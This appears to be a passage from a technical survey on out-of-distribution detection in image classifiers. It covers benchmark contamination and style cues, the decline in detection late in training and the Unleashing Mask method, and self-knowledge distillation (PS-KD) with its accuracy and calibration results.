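Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a clean replacement. They chose 64 unfamiliar classes, most of them species, and checked every picture themselves, with a network's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the 1,000 familiar classes. They discarded any picture with a partly visible ID object and any doubtful case, which left 5,879 images. Some of its classes are still hard to detect. A strong vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score accepted as ID 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it tended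 to mistake for sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it mistook for bagels.

OpenOOD 1.5 includes NINCO in its near-OOD group for ImageNet but pairs it with SSB-hard, where the audit found 41.6% of the images to be ID. The problem should be smaller for ImageNet-200, because objects from the other 800 ImageNet classes are OOD for a network trained on only 200. On the full ImageNet, a near-OOD average that includes SSB-hard is somewhat suspect.

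A more serious mistake is to label a class unfamiliar when the network has trained on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake in a test on scanned documents, where a detector's AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, was among the training classes, and the detector had used those memos as examples of familiar documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%.

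He turned the symptom into a check for leaks. If a classifier trained on labels for the two groups separates them almost perfectly, while the best ordinary detector stays below 65% AUROC, the supposedly unfamiliar class has probably leaked into the training data. Across 24 standard pairs of datasets, the check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which he attributes to the pair being hard rather than to a leak. This kind of leak therefore seems rare in the standard benchmarks, though the check is not designed to find individual stray images such as the zebras.

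### Settings fitted to the test data

Tuning a detector on images like those in the test can also make it look better than it is. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN this way. They kept the tuning images out of the test, so the detector could not memorise individual test pictures, but it could still learn what the dataset looks like.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of a detector's gain came from recognising the dataset. They fitted a detector on one half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half, then fitted it on different unfamiliar datasets and tested it on the same images. The gap between the two results is the part of the gain that came from recognition. Each cell gives the average AUROC, first with the test dataset seen during fitting and then with it unseen, over 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 designs.

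| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 / 89.1 | 80.8 / 80.8 |
| One constant | 89.9 / 89.4 | 82.3 / 80.8 |
| A linear rule on 13 summary measures | 92.1 / 90.2 | 85.2 / 80.4 |
| A linear rule on all the features | 98.9 / 91.7 | 94.5 / 74.7 |

The linear rule that uses all the features seems to gain almost 14 points over no fitting on CIFAR-100, but it loses six points on a dataset it was not fitted on.

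Lee and Kang found no inflation in results when they chose a single constant on OpenOOD's tuning images, even though those images come from the same collection as one of the test sets. Fitting only one number gives a detector little room to learn the features of a particular dataset. The finding does not extend to methods that fit more, which need to be tested on images from a source not used for fitting.

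In version 1.5, outlier exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the far-OOD AUROC only from 77.8% to 81.4%. The pattern was reversed in the paper that introduced the method, where near-OOD detection hardly improved. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger near-OOD gain to the training outliers' similarity to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. The outliers and Tiny ImageNet have no classes in common, but both come from ImageNet.

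### Style as a giveaway

A detector can separate two datasets without recognising any objects if the pictures differ enough in style. MNIST's digits are white on black and CIFAR-10's photographs are in colour, so a score that responded to missing colour would do very well on that pair. Resizing can also create such differences. Liang and colleagues made several of ODIN's out-of-distribution sets by shrinking larger pictures to CIFAR's size. Zhang and colleagues excluded two of these sets from OpenOOD because the resizing had left obvious artefacts that made detection trivial.

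*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) distinguishes semantic shift (new classes) from covariate shift (changed conditions), and criticises OOD benchmarks for not specifying which they test. Most far-OOD datasets change both class and style.

Tests that separate changes of style from changes of class show that detectors are very sensitive to style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares images of new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes in other styles, such as drawings. Modern detectors flagged the familiar classes in a new style more readily than the new classes. In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph correctly with almost 100% confidence, and the energy, ViM and ReAct scores all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After a modest change of style, the correct label and the prediction stayed the same, but the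 photograph ranked as more familiar than only 83.7% of the new-class images by energy and about 61% by ViM and ReAct.

OpenOOD 1.5 includes a harder variant of its ImageNet tests, which adds blurred, noisy, redrawn and newly collected pictures of the familiar classes and counts them as in-distribution. On the full ImageNet, the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than ten points. How much this matters in practice depends on whether an operator wants unusual pictures of familiar classes, such as a dog in fog, to be flagged.

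Style differences between in-distribution and OOD images make a test easier and raise a detector's score, while contamination lowers it, both for reasons unrelated to recognising new classes. Averaging results across test sets also hides poor performance on the hard ones. For example, a detector that accepts as in-distribution 60% of the images in one near-OOD set and 5% in each of three far-OOD sets has an average FPR95 of about 19%.

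Simple images are still useful as a safety check. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on plain black, white and grey images, like those a broken or covered camera might produce. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis and ViM scores classified all of these images as in-distribution, while MSP rejected them all.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues published a test set that avoids contamination and the usual stylistic clues. Its images come from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 pictures researchers normally use as familiar test images.

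They started from ReImageNet, a project that had relabelled the whole validation set and left 2,597 images without any ImageNet class. Two trained annotators independently examined each of these images, along with its original label, a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the ImageNet classes that looked most similar, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label. If the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree.

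The annotators accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and could see no ImageNet object in it. One accepted image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". In total, 655 images passed, covering 522 different things. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class, and the annotators could not decide on the other 980.

The team combined eight networks trained or adapted on ImageNet with 21 post-hoc detectors. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, so even the best combination accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. EVA02-L, the network that did best elsewhere, had an FPR95 of 65.0% on this test set, compared with an average of 21.2% on 14 others, using the best detector for each set. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error with 655 images is below four points.

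The images contain enough information to tell familiar objects from unfamiliar ones, but detectors given only the familiar classes make poor use of it. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which compare a picture with written class names. When they supplied a list of plausible unfamiliar names from a language model, the best FPR95 was 51.3%. It fell to 6.0% when they supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, though no operator would have those names.

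It is less clear why the set is so hard. The lack of stylistic clues probably matters, since familiar and unfamiliar pictures were collected the same way. But the process also selected for difficulty, because people had already mistaken each of the unfamiliar pictures for an ImageNet class. Just over half of these pictures show a close relative of the class they were originally labeled as. The others were also hard. With an MSP-like score, the vision-language models accepted 75.6% of them as familiar on average, compared with 83.1% of the close relatives.

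Some networks may also have been trained on Denison barbs labelled "electric ray", because ImageNet's training pictures went through similar labelling. It would be reasonable for such a network to classify the fish as familiar. The 64.4% is therefore best read as a result on deliberately hard cases, and it does not predict how many unfamiliar images a detector would miss in ordinary use.

### Checking a claimed gain

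If the test sets are clean and the settings were chosen using separate data, five checks catch most misleading claims that a new training method improves detection.

1. Both results should use the same network design and the same training recipe apart from the new method. In version 1.5, a different way of altering the training pictures was enough to raise ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%.
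2. Both networks should use the same detection score, preferably with results for several scores. Otherwise the gain may come from the score.
3. The gain should be larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. Over three runs on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.25 points for MSP but 2.4 points for the Mahalanobis score.
4. ID accuracy should hold up. CSI, a contrastive training method, beat MSP by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10's near-OOD images, but the network's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 91.2%.
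5. Near-OOD and far-OOD results should appear separately. On the full ImageNet, ViM beat MSP by 7.5 points on far-OOD images and lost by 3.9 on near-OOD ones, so a single average would show a gain.

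## Why detection can worsen late in training

A classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar images can peak before training ends, even though its accuracy on familiar images usually keeps improving until the end. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images better after about 60 epochs (passes through the training images) than at the end of training. Comparisons of training methods nearly always test the finished network, so they can miss an earlier peak.

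The experiment comes from *Unleashing Mask* (2023) by Jianing Zhu and colleagues, who found that detection peaked before the end of training in different settings. They attribute the later decline to the atypical training images that a network learns last, and they propose a way to make a trained network forget them.

### Worse detection, falling test loss

In Zhu's experiment, the test loss was still falling when detection began to worsen, so by the usual measure the network was still getting better at classifying images. The network therefore didn't show the usual sign of overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training images and gets worse on new ones. That sign is a test loss that starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling.

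People who have only familiar images can't rely on early stopping, the standard remedy for overfitting, to find the version of the network that detects unfamiliar images best. Early stopping keeps the version with the lowest loss on held-out images, which here would have been a late one, after detection had peaked.

The two trends can coexist because the test loss is computed only on familiar images. Suppose that between epoch 60 and the end of training, the probability of the right label on a typical test photograph rises from 90% to 95%, so its loss falls from 0.105 to 0.051. Meanwhile, the energy threshold that accepts 95% of familiar test images rises from 8 to 8.5, and the energy score of a fox rises from 7 to 9.5. The fox's score now exceeds the threshold, so the network accepts it as familiar even though it has become better at classifying dogs.

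Text classifiers had already shown the same pattern. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) fine-tuned three pretrained language models on tasks such as judging film reviews and tested detection at intervals between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps. The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss did not rise even at 20,000. Longer training still hurt detection for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. FPR worsened more than AUROC. These results are good independent evidence that detection can decline without overfitting. They are weaker evidence about the cause, since fine-tuning may also overwrite useful features from pretraining, which a CIFAR-10 classifier trained from scratch does not have.

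*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found something similar in image-generating models trained without class labels. The detection score was how much the model's weights would change if it trained on the image. One of these models, Glow, often detected OOD images at least as well when partly trained as when fully trained. But the paper picks the best epochs for each dataset, which favours partial training. If eight saved versions of a model were equally good and their AUROCs differed only by noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the eight would still beat the last by about 1.4 points on average. The same bias can affect a peak picked from any single training curve.

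### Do better classifiers detect better?

The common assumption that a more accurate classifier is also a better detector could be true even if detection worsens late in training. The assumption compares finished networks with one another, while the late decline occurs within a single network as it trains. *Unleashing Mask* discusses the apparent conflict in an appendix.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training strategies, using 21 post-hoc detectors and eight out-of-distribution test sets. Detection improved with accuracy up to a point, then declined when advanced training recipes raised accuracy above the baseline. The results also depended strongly on the combination of detector and training recipe.

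This supports the claim that a network can become more accurate without getting better at detection, but it only weakly supports Zhu's explanation. Modern training recipes often blend or distort the images, which should make individual images harder to memorise, so the decline among these 56 networks may well have another cause.

### Atypical samples and memorisation

Zhu's team asked what the network was still learning after the peak. By then it handled most training pictures easily. The rest were largely atypical samples, which look unlike most others of their class, such as a dog photographed from directly above or one with a fox's colouring.

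A network can learn such a picture only by memorising it, in a sense that researchers have made precise. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) gives the standard definition. For training picture $i$ with label $y_i$, training set $D$ and training procedure $A$,

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first probability is for networks trained on the whole set, the second for networks trained without that one picture. If 97% of the networks that saw the odd dog label it correctly, against 22% of those that did not, its score is 0.75. An ordinary dog might score 0.01, because thousands of similar dogs teach the network the same thing. (Pictures with wrong labels also get high scores, since nothing else in the data supports the label.)

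The proposed link to detection is that fitting the fox-coloured dog requires the network to treat reddish fur and pointed ears as signs of a dog, so it then responds more strongly to real foxes.

Memorising a picture raises the scores of unfamiliar images only if they share its peculiarities. It may also raise the scores of the unusual familiar test images that set the threshold. FPR95 gets worse only if the unfamiliar images near the threshold gain more than the threshold does. In the earlier example, the fox gained 2.5 and the threshold only 0.5, but the argument doesn't guarantee those proportions.

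### Masking weights to find the right loss

If memorising atypical samples worsens detection, a finished network might recover by forgetting them. It is hard to know how much it should forget, because in-distribution images alone are not enough to identify the point in training when detection was best, and the finished network is well past that point.

Unleashing Mask (UM), the method named in the paper's title, estimates the point by damaging the network slightly. It multiplies the weights of the finished network $f^*$ by a mask $m_\delta$ of ones and zeros, which switches some of them off. The setting $\delta$ controls how many. The masked network should do worst on the pictures it held on to most precariously, the atypical ones. Its average cross-entropy loss on the training images becomes the target:

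$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_{\text{CE}}(m_\delta \odot f^*)$$

The method then puts the mask aside and tunes the original, complete network towards that loss:

$$L_{\text{UM}}(f) = \big|\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(f) - \hat{\ell}\,\big| + \hat{\ell}$$

The constant at the end does not affect the tuning. A finished network starts with a loss below the target, so the expression inside the bars is negative and lowering $L_{\text{UM}}$ raises the cross-entropy, the reverse of ordinary training. If the loss rises above the target, the sign flips and ordinary training resumes, so the loss settles near $\hat{\ell}$. The tuning uses only familiar images.

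The target is an average loss, so it doesn't determine which pictures the network forgets. For example, the finished network might give the correct label 99.9% probability on 95 typical training pictures and 90% on five atypical ones, for an average loss of 0.006. With some weights masked, the probabilities drop to 99% and 30%, and the average loss rises to 0.070. The tuned network could reach 0.070 by forgetting the five atypical pictures or by giving the correct label 93% probability on every picture.

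The gradient steers it towards the atypical pictures. The size of the gradient on the correct class's logit is proportional to one minus that class's probability, so at the start it is 100 times as large for each atypical picture as for each typical one (0.1 against 0.001). The five atypical pictures together contribute 84% of the total. But the model uses the same weights for all the pictures, so a change that raises the loss on the fox-coloured dog can also raise it on other dogs.

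### UMAP: a mask instead of new weights

The second version of the method, UMAP (Unleashing Mask Adopts Pruning), leaves the weights as they are. It looks for a mask $m$ that brings the network to the same target loss:

$$L_{\text{UMAP}}(m) = \big|\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(m \odot f^*) - \hat{\ell}\,\big| + \hat{\ell}$$

The mask $m_\delta$ still supplies the target and plays no further part. Training adjusts only $m$.

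Because the original weights are kept, a system can remove the mask at any time. It can take the detection score from the pruned network and the label from the complete one, which leaves ID accuracy unchanged. This requires a second pass through the network for each image and one stored on/off entry per weight. With UM, an operator can return to the original network only by keeping a copy of it.

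### What the method achieved in 2023

The table gives FPR95 with the energy score, in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished network | 42.69 | 78.46 |
| After UM | 33.29 | 74.05 |
| With UMAP | 30.71 | 72.21 |

The CIFAR-10 result is a real improvement for a method that needs no outliers and no training from scratch. It is also better evidence than the training curve, because nobody had to pick the best epoch afterwards. But the differences between untreated networks are about as large as this improvement. Liu and colleagues' Wide ResNet matched UM's result with the plain energy score, and outlier exposure then did far better.

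The case is much weaker on CIFAR-100, where FPR95 fell by four to six points but AUROC did not rise. If the detector accepts fewer unfamiliar images at the 95% threshold and AUROC does not change, the ranking must have got worse at other thresholds, so an operator who uses one of those might see no benefit or a loss.

UM also cut ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.86% to 64.55%. In a stream of 1,000,000 images of which 1,000 are OOD, its lower FPR95 would help catch about 44 more OOD images, but the network would mislabel about 103,000 more ID images, counted before the detector flags any. That trade would not be worth making. Using UMAP for detection and the original network for labels avoids the accuracy loss, leaving only the small gain in detection.

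The theory of memorisation suggests why forgetting reduces accuracy so much. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* cites a result that a classifier must memorise labels to come close to the best possible accuracy when the data have a long tail, meaning many rare kinds of picture. For example, one fox-coloured dog in the training set may be the only guide to the few fox-coloured dogs in the test set. CIFAR-100 has 500 training pictures per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000, so a rare kind of picture in CIFAR-100 is more likely to have just one or two examples. Yang and Xu (2025), in *Strengthen Out-of-Distribution Detection Capability with Progressive Self-Knowledge Distillation*, accept that late memorisation hurts detection but object to direct forgetting because of this loss of accuracy. Their method, PSKD, trains on softer targets instead.

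The method also requires the operator to choose what share of the weights to mask. *Unleashing Mask* considers choosing it with a validation set that contains outliers. Lee and Kang's later results suggest that fitting a single number is fairly harmless, but using outliers weakens the claim that familiar images are enough.

### Are atypical samples the cause?

To test their explanation, Zhu's team tuned networks separately on typical and on atypical samples. Detection was worse after tuning on the atypical ones, as the explanation predicts.

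The experiment partly compares a network that changed with one that hardly did. A network that already assigns 99.9% probability to the correct class of a typical picture barely changes when it trains on that picture again, whereas atypical pictures change its weights considerably. A fairer control would match the size of the change. Late training also mixes both kinds of picture, and the typical ones may limit some of the damage caused by training on atypical pictures alone.

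The paper adds a theorem that assumes the data come from a mixture of Gaussians, where each cluster of images is a smooth cloud and an atypical image is one far from the centre of its cloud. Real classes are less regular. Fox-coloured dogs, for example, may form a small cluster of their own, and Sun, Ming and colleagues had already rejected the Gaussian assumption. The theorem shows that the proposed mechanism is coherent, but it cannot establish that the mechanism operates in a deep network between epoch 60 and the end of training.

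The memorisation explanation does not easily account for the method's results on near-OOD images, where detection stayed the same or got worse. If memorising a fox-coloured dog makes a network accept foxes, then forgetting that dog should help most with foxes and least with house numbers. One possible reason is that forgetting also lowers the scores of unusual test images from the known classes, and near-OOD images are the ones a detector most easily confuses with those. If so, forgetting atypical samples has an inherent drawback in the cases where detection is hardest.

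### A rival explanation

Late in training, as a classifier approaches neural collapse, its features also gradually lose the differences between images of the same class, including some that could have helped identify an unfamiliar image. On this account, detection worsens because training compresses the features, whether or not any particular image is unusual.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites a finding by Haas and colleagues that features close to neural collapse make unfamiliar images harder to separate from familiar ones, and that scaling the features to a fixed length partly fixes this. It adds that features are compressed especially severely in networks trained on a single domain of images.

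Other studies suggest the opposite. *NECO* (2023) saved a ResNet-18 at intervals over 350 epochs and a vision transformer over 6,000 steps, and measured the angle between the mean feature vector of each familiar class and that of all the unfamiliar images. The angle moved towards 90 degrees during training, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart. But the mean doesn't show where individual unfamiliar images lie. If one image's feature vector points partly towards the dog mean and another's points away from it by the same amount, their mean is at right angles to the dog mean, but a detector may still accept the first image as familiar.

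*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that stronger collapse is associated with better detection. In a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the more collapsed part of the network had an average detection error of 83.2% across eight unfamiliar datasets, compared with 90.9% for the less collapsed part. About half of that gap comes from one dataset, CIFAR. The study compares two parts of the same network, so it doesn't show how detection changes during training.

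Zhu's results are consistent with both accounts, because raising the training loss makes a network forget atypical samples and very probably loosens the collapsed features too. Training a network from the start without the most memorised pictures would be more informative. If detection still peaked and then declined, atypical samples could not be the main cause.

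## How a network learns from its own predictions

Progressive self-knowledge distillation (PSKD) trains a network on softer targets that come partly from its own earlier predictions. The technique developed from knowledge distillation, which engineers first used to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one.

### Teacher and student

Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique and gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They credit the idea to Rich Caruana and his collaborators, who had already compressed a group of networks into a single small one. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) covers some later methods that also match the teacher's internal features, but born-again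 networks and PS-KD, described below, use only the teacher's outputs.

An ordinary label is a hard target, which puts all the probability on one class. For the dog photograph with logits of 9, 7 and 5, the hard target is (1, 0, 0) for dog, cat and horse. A teacher's output for the same picture might be (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). This soft target also shows that the picture looks more like a cat than a horse.

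The useful differences can be tiny. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network gives one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and reverses these probabilities for another 2. The ratio shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small hardly affect the cross-entropy. Distillation therefore raises the softmax temperature $T$, as ODIN does. At $T = 4$, the dog photograph's probabilities become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The student trains at the same temperature and uses $T = 1$ afterwards.

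The full loss combines the label with the teacher's output:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, H(y,\, p) + \alpha\, T^2\, H(\tilde q,\, \tilde p)$$

Here $H(a, b) = -\sum_k a_k \log b_k$ is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the hard target, $p$ is the student's output, and $\tilde q$ and $\tilde p$ are the teacher's and student's outputs at temperature $T$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the teacher's output counts. Raising the temperature scales the gradient of the second term by about $1/T^2$, and the factor $T^2$ compensates for this.

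On handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors, and a smaller network trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the teacher's outputs at $T = 20$, it made 74. Part of that gain may be due to a weak baseline, because the teacher was trained with two forms of regularisation (ways of limiting overfitting) and shifted copies of the images, while the smaller network was trained without any of these.

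Hinton and colleagues found better evidence that soft targets carry information about similarity when they removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still learned to recognise 3s, apparently from the small "3" probabilities that the teacher gave to other digits. It got 133 of the 1,010 test 3s wrong, and only 14 after they raised the constant added to the logit for 3. They chose that constant using the test set, but adjusting one number could not have taught the network to recognise a digit.

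Much of this similarity information seems to come from the data rather than the teacher's size. Kang and Kim (2026), in *What Do Students Learn*, took a large teacher trained on CIFAR-100 and averaged the probabilities it gave each wrong class. They compared these with how often a smaller network, trained without a teacher, confused the same classes. The correlation was about 0.85, although individual values often differed. If a small network's own mistakes already reflect which classes look alike, it may not need a larger teacher.

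### Born-again networks

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave the teacher and student the same design. They trained the teacher in the ordinary way, then trained the student from new random weights to match the teacher's outputs, without raising the temperature. The student could then teach a third network. This method is now called self-distillation, which *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (2026) defines as training on the same data with a mixture of the labels and the teacher's predictions.

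Many students beat their teachers. The table gives test error on CIFAR-100, in percent, for four sizes of DenseNet.

| DenseNet | Teacher | Student, teacher's outputs only | Student, outputs and labels | Student, scrambled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.68 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.93 | 17.43 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.50 | 16.84 |
| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.41 | 16.34 |

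For the last column, the team shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except its top one, which removes the information about which classes look alike. Between a quarter and three fifths of the improvement remained. Some of the benefit must therefore come from softer targets themselves, or from how the teacher's confidence varies between pictures.

The gains are less reliable on CIFAR-10, where three of the eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. (The paper's text says none did, but its table shows otherwise.) Results for later generations were also mixed. The third student of the 80-80 network reached 15.5%, while the third student of the 90-60 network did worse than the second.

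Researchers still disagree about whether distillation works by leading the student to a better solution or by making the same solution easier to reach. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, support the second view by proving that distillation and ordinary training converge to the same solution for two simple kinds of model. In the first kind, which includes linear regression, distillation gets closer to that solution in the same number of steps because the teacher's predictions are less noisy than individual labels. This account fits born-again networks poorly, because a student converging to the same solution as its fully trained teacher should not outperform it. But the theorem may not extend to deep networks, which have many possible solutions.

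### PS-KD: last epoch's network as teacher

Born-again training needs a complete training run before the student can start. In *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2021) fitted the teacher and the student into a single run. Their method, progressive self-knowledge distillation (PS-KD), is a general training method. It is different from Yang and Xu's PSKD, without the hyphen, which is a detection method that chooses its teacher by a different rule.

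In PS-KD, the teacher is the network as it stood at the end of the previous epoch. The target for picture $x$ in epoch $t$ is

$$\tilde y_t = (1-\alpha_t)\, y + \alpha_t\, p_{t-1}(x), \qquad \alpha_t = \alpha_{\text{end}}\, \frac{t}{N}$$

where $p_{t-1}(x)$ is the previous epoch's prediction and $N$ is the number of epochs. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the current prediction, with no temperature. The weight $\alpha_t$ starts near zero because the network's early predictions are poor, then grows in a straight line. With 300 epochs and a final weight of 0.8, as in the CIFAR-100 tests, it is 0.2 at epoch 75 and 0.4 at epoch 150. In a test on a DenseNet, the growing weight gave a lower error than a weight fixed at 0.8 throughout.

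The system can keep a copy of the previous network in memory and run each picture through it, or it can save every prediction to disk. Saving the predictions for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training pictures and 100 classes, means storing five million numbers.

### One training step

Suppose the classes are dog, cat, horse and lorry, and the picture shows a dog. In the previous epoch the network predicted (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05). With a mixing weight of 0.5, the target is halfway between that prediction and the label:

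$$0.5 \times (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.5 \times (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) = (0.80,\ 0.125,\ 0.05,\ 0.025)$$

The gradient of cross-entropy on a class's logit is the current probability minus the target probability. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction to the gradient. If the network now gives dog a probability of 0.95, the gradient on the dog logit is

- $0.95 - 1 = -0.05$ with the hard label, so training raises the logit;
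- $0.95 - 0.80 = +0.15$ with the soft target, so training lowers it.

The label is still dog and the network is still right, but training now makes it less confident.

This reversal happens only when confidence rises so fast that the total probability of the wrong classes falls below $\alpha_t$ times its previous value. Here it fell from 0.40 to 0.05, well below half of its previous value. If the network had already given dog 0.95 in the previous epoch, the target would be 0.975 and the gradient −0.025, which still raises the logit but is half the size of the gradient from the hard label.

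PS-KD therefore slows the rise in confidence without setting a limit. If the network matched its target exactly every time and the weight stayed at 0.5, the dog probability would go from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 over three epochs, and continue towards 1. The wrong-class probabilities would shrink in proportion, so cat would stay 2.5 times as likely as horse. Label smoothing, an older method, does set a limit, because it mixes the label with an equal probability for every class. With four classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, the target for dog is always 0.925, and the targets for cat and lorry are both 0.025.

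Kim and colleagues argue that their method also shifts attention towards hard pictures. Writing $p$ for the probability of the correct class, they show that the soft target multiplies the size of the gradient by

$$1 - \alpha_t\, \frac{1-p_{t-1}}{1-p_t}$$

At a weight of 0.5, a hard picture that improves from 0.30 to 0.32 keeps 49% of its gradient, while an easy one that improves from 0.90 to 0.92 keeps 38%. The derivation assumes that the weight is small enough that no gradient changes sign. In the worked step, the gradient does change sign, from −0.05 to +0.15. The formula correctly gives a ratio of −3, but a negative ratio no longer measures attention. It is also unclear whether emphasizing hard pictures would help a detector, since Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline in detection to the late learning of atypical pictures.

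### Accuracy and calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch by grouping test images with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. If a network's confidence averages 80% on a group of 1,000 images and it labels 700 correctly, that group's gap is 10 percentage points.

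Each cell below gives the test error, then the ECE, in percent. The first five rows are for CIFAR-100 and the last is for ImageNet.

| Network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | PS-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.2 / 11.8 | 20.9 / 10.8 | 20.8 / 1.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.8 / 10.0 | 19.8 / 3.4 | 19.4 / 6.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.1 / 7.3 | 19.8 / 3.8 | 18.7 / 3.7 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 18.7 / 4.2 | 17.6 / 22.1 | 17.3 / 9.2 |
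| PyramidNet-200 | 16.8 / 8.0 | 17.8 / 3.5 | 15.5 / 1.8 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 22.2 / 3.8 | 21.7 / 3.9 | 21.4 / 2.5 |

PS-KD had the lowest error in every row, but it made calibration worse on ResNeXt-29. The final weight of 0.8 came from tuning on ResNet-18, which became underconfident at higher weights. Retuning the weight for ResNeXt-29 lowered the ECE only to 6.3%, still higher than with ordinary training.

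PS-KD seems sensitive to this weight, although the paper describes it as fairly robust. In an ImageNet search reported in the supplement, Kim and colleagues found that a final weight of 0.3 gave an error of 21.5% and an ECE of 1.9%. A weight of 0.8 gave an error of 22.4% and an ECE of 13.7%, both worse than ordinary training (22.0% and 5.1%). The weight will probably need to be tuned again for a new dataset.

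Another team also measured accuracy gains from PS-KD. In *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification*, Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) found that it raised accuracy by about two points on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 and by about one point on Tiny ImageNet. The gain was only about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and on a vision transformer for CIFAR-100.

Adelöw and colleagues object that PS-KD keeps mixing in the hard label, which drives the network towards neural collapse and erases the wrong-class information that the method depends on. The idealised sequence above shows the same effect, with the wrong-class total halving every epoch. Their method adds the label only at the start. For convolutional networks, the label counts as 1,000 votes, each epoch's prediction adds one vote, and older votes lose 1% of their weight per epoch. By this rule, the label still supplies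 about 85% of the target after 100 epochs. The method beat PS-KD by almost two points on Tiny ImageNet but did slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

A well-calibrated network can still be a poor out-of-distribution detector. A network that is 80% confident on every familiar image and right on 80% of them has an ECE of zero, but if it is also 80% confident about foxes, its confidence does not distinguish them from dogs. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that distillation, by matching a teacher's outputs, transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

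More relevantly, the PS-KD paper reports that the method helped MSP separate correct from wrong predictions on all five CIFAR-100 networks, whereas label smoothing made the separation much worse on three of them. The paper did not test Hendrycks and Gimpel's other task, detecting unfamiliar images.

### Early uses in detection

*Three Factors to Improve Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) added self-distillation to outlier exposure to limit the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. The method makes two copies of the trained network, freezes one as the teacher and fine-tunes the other as the student. The student's loss combines cross-entropy on the labels, the outlier exposure term and a distillation term at temperature 4.

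In the paper's main comparison on CIFAR-10, the version with distillation had a lower FPR95 than the version without it (15.4% versus 18.8%) and higher accuracy (93.4% versus 93.1%). But it also gave the outlier term a weight of 5 instead of 0.5. A later table in the paper separates the effects of the two changes. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then FPR95, in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Outlier weight | Distillation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
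|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no | 93.1 / 18.8 | 73.9 / 53.4 |
| 0.5 | yes | 93.7 / 22.4 | 75.6 / 57.8 |
| 2 | yes | 93.6 / 17.1 | 75.1 / 52.3 |
| 5 | no | 92.5 / 17.5 | 72.2 / 48.6 |
| 5 | yes | 93.4 / 15.4 | 74.2 / 48.5 |

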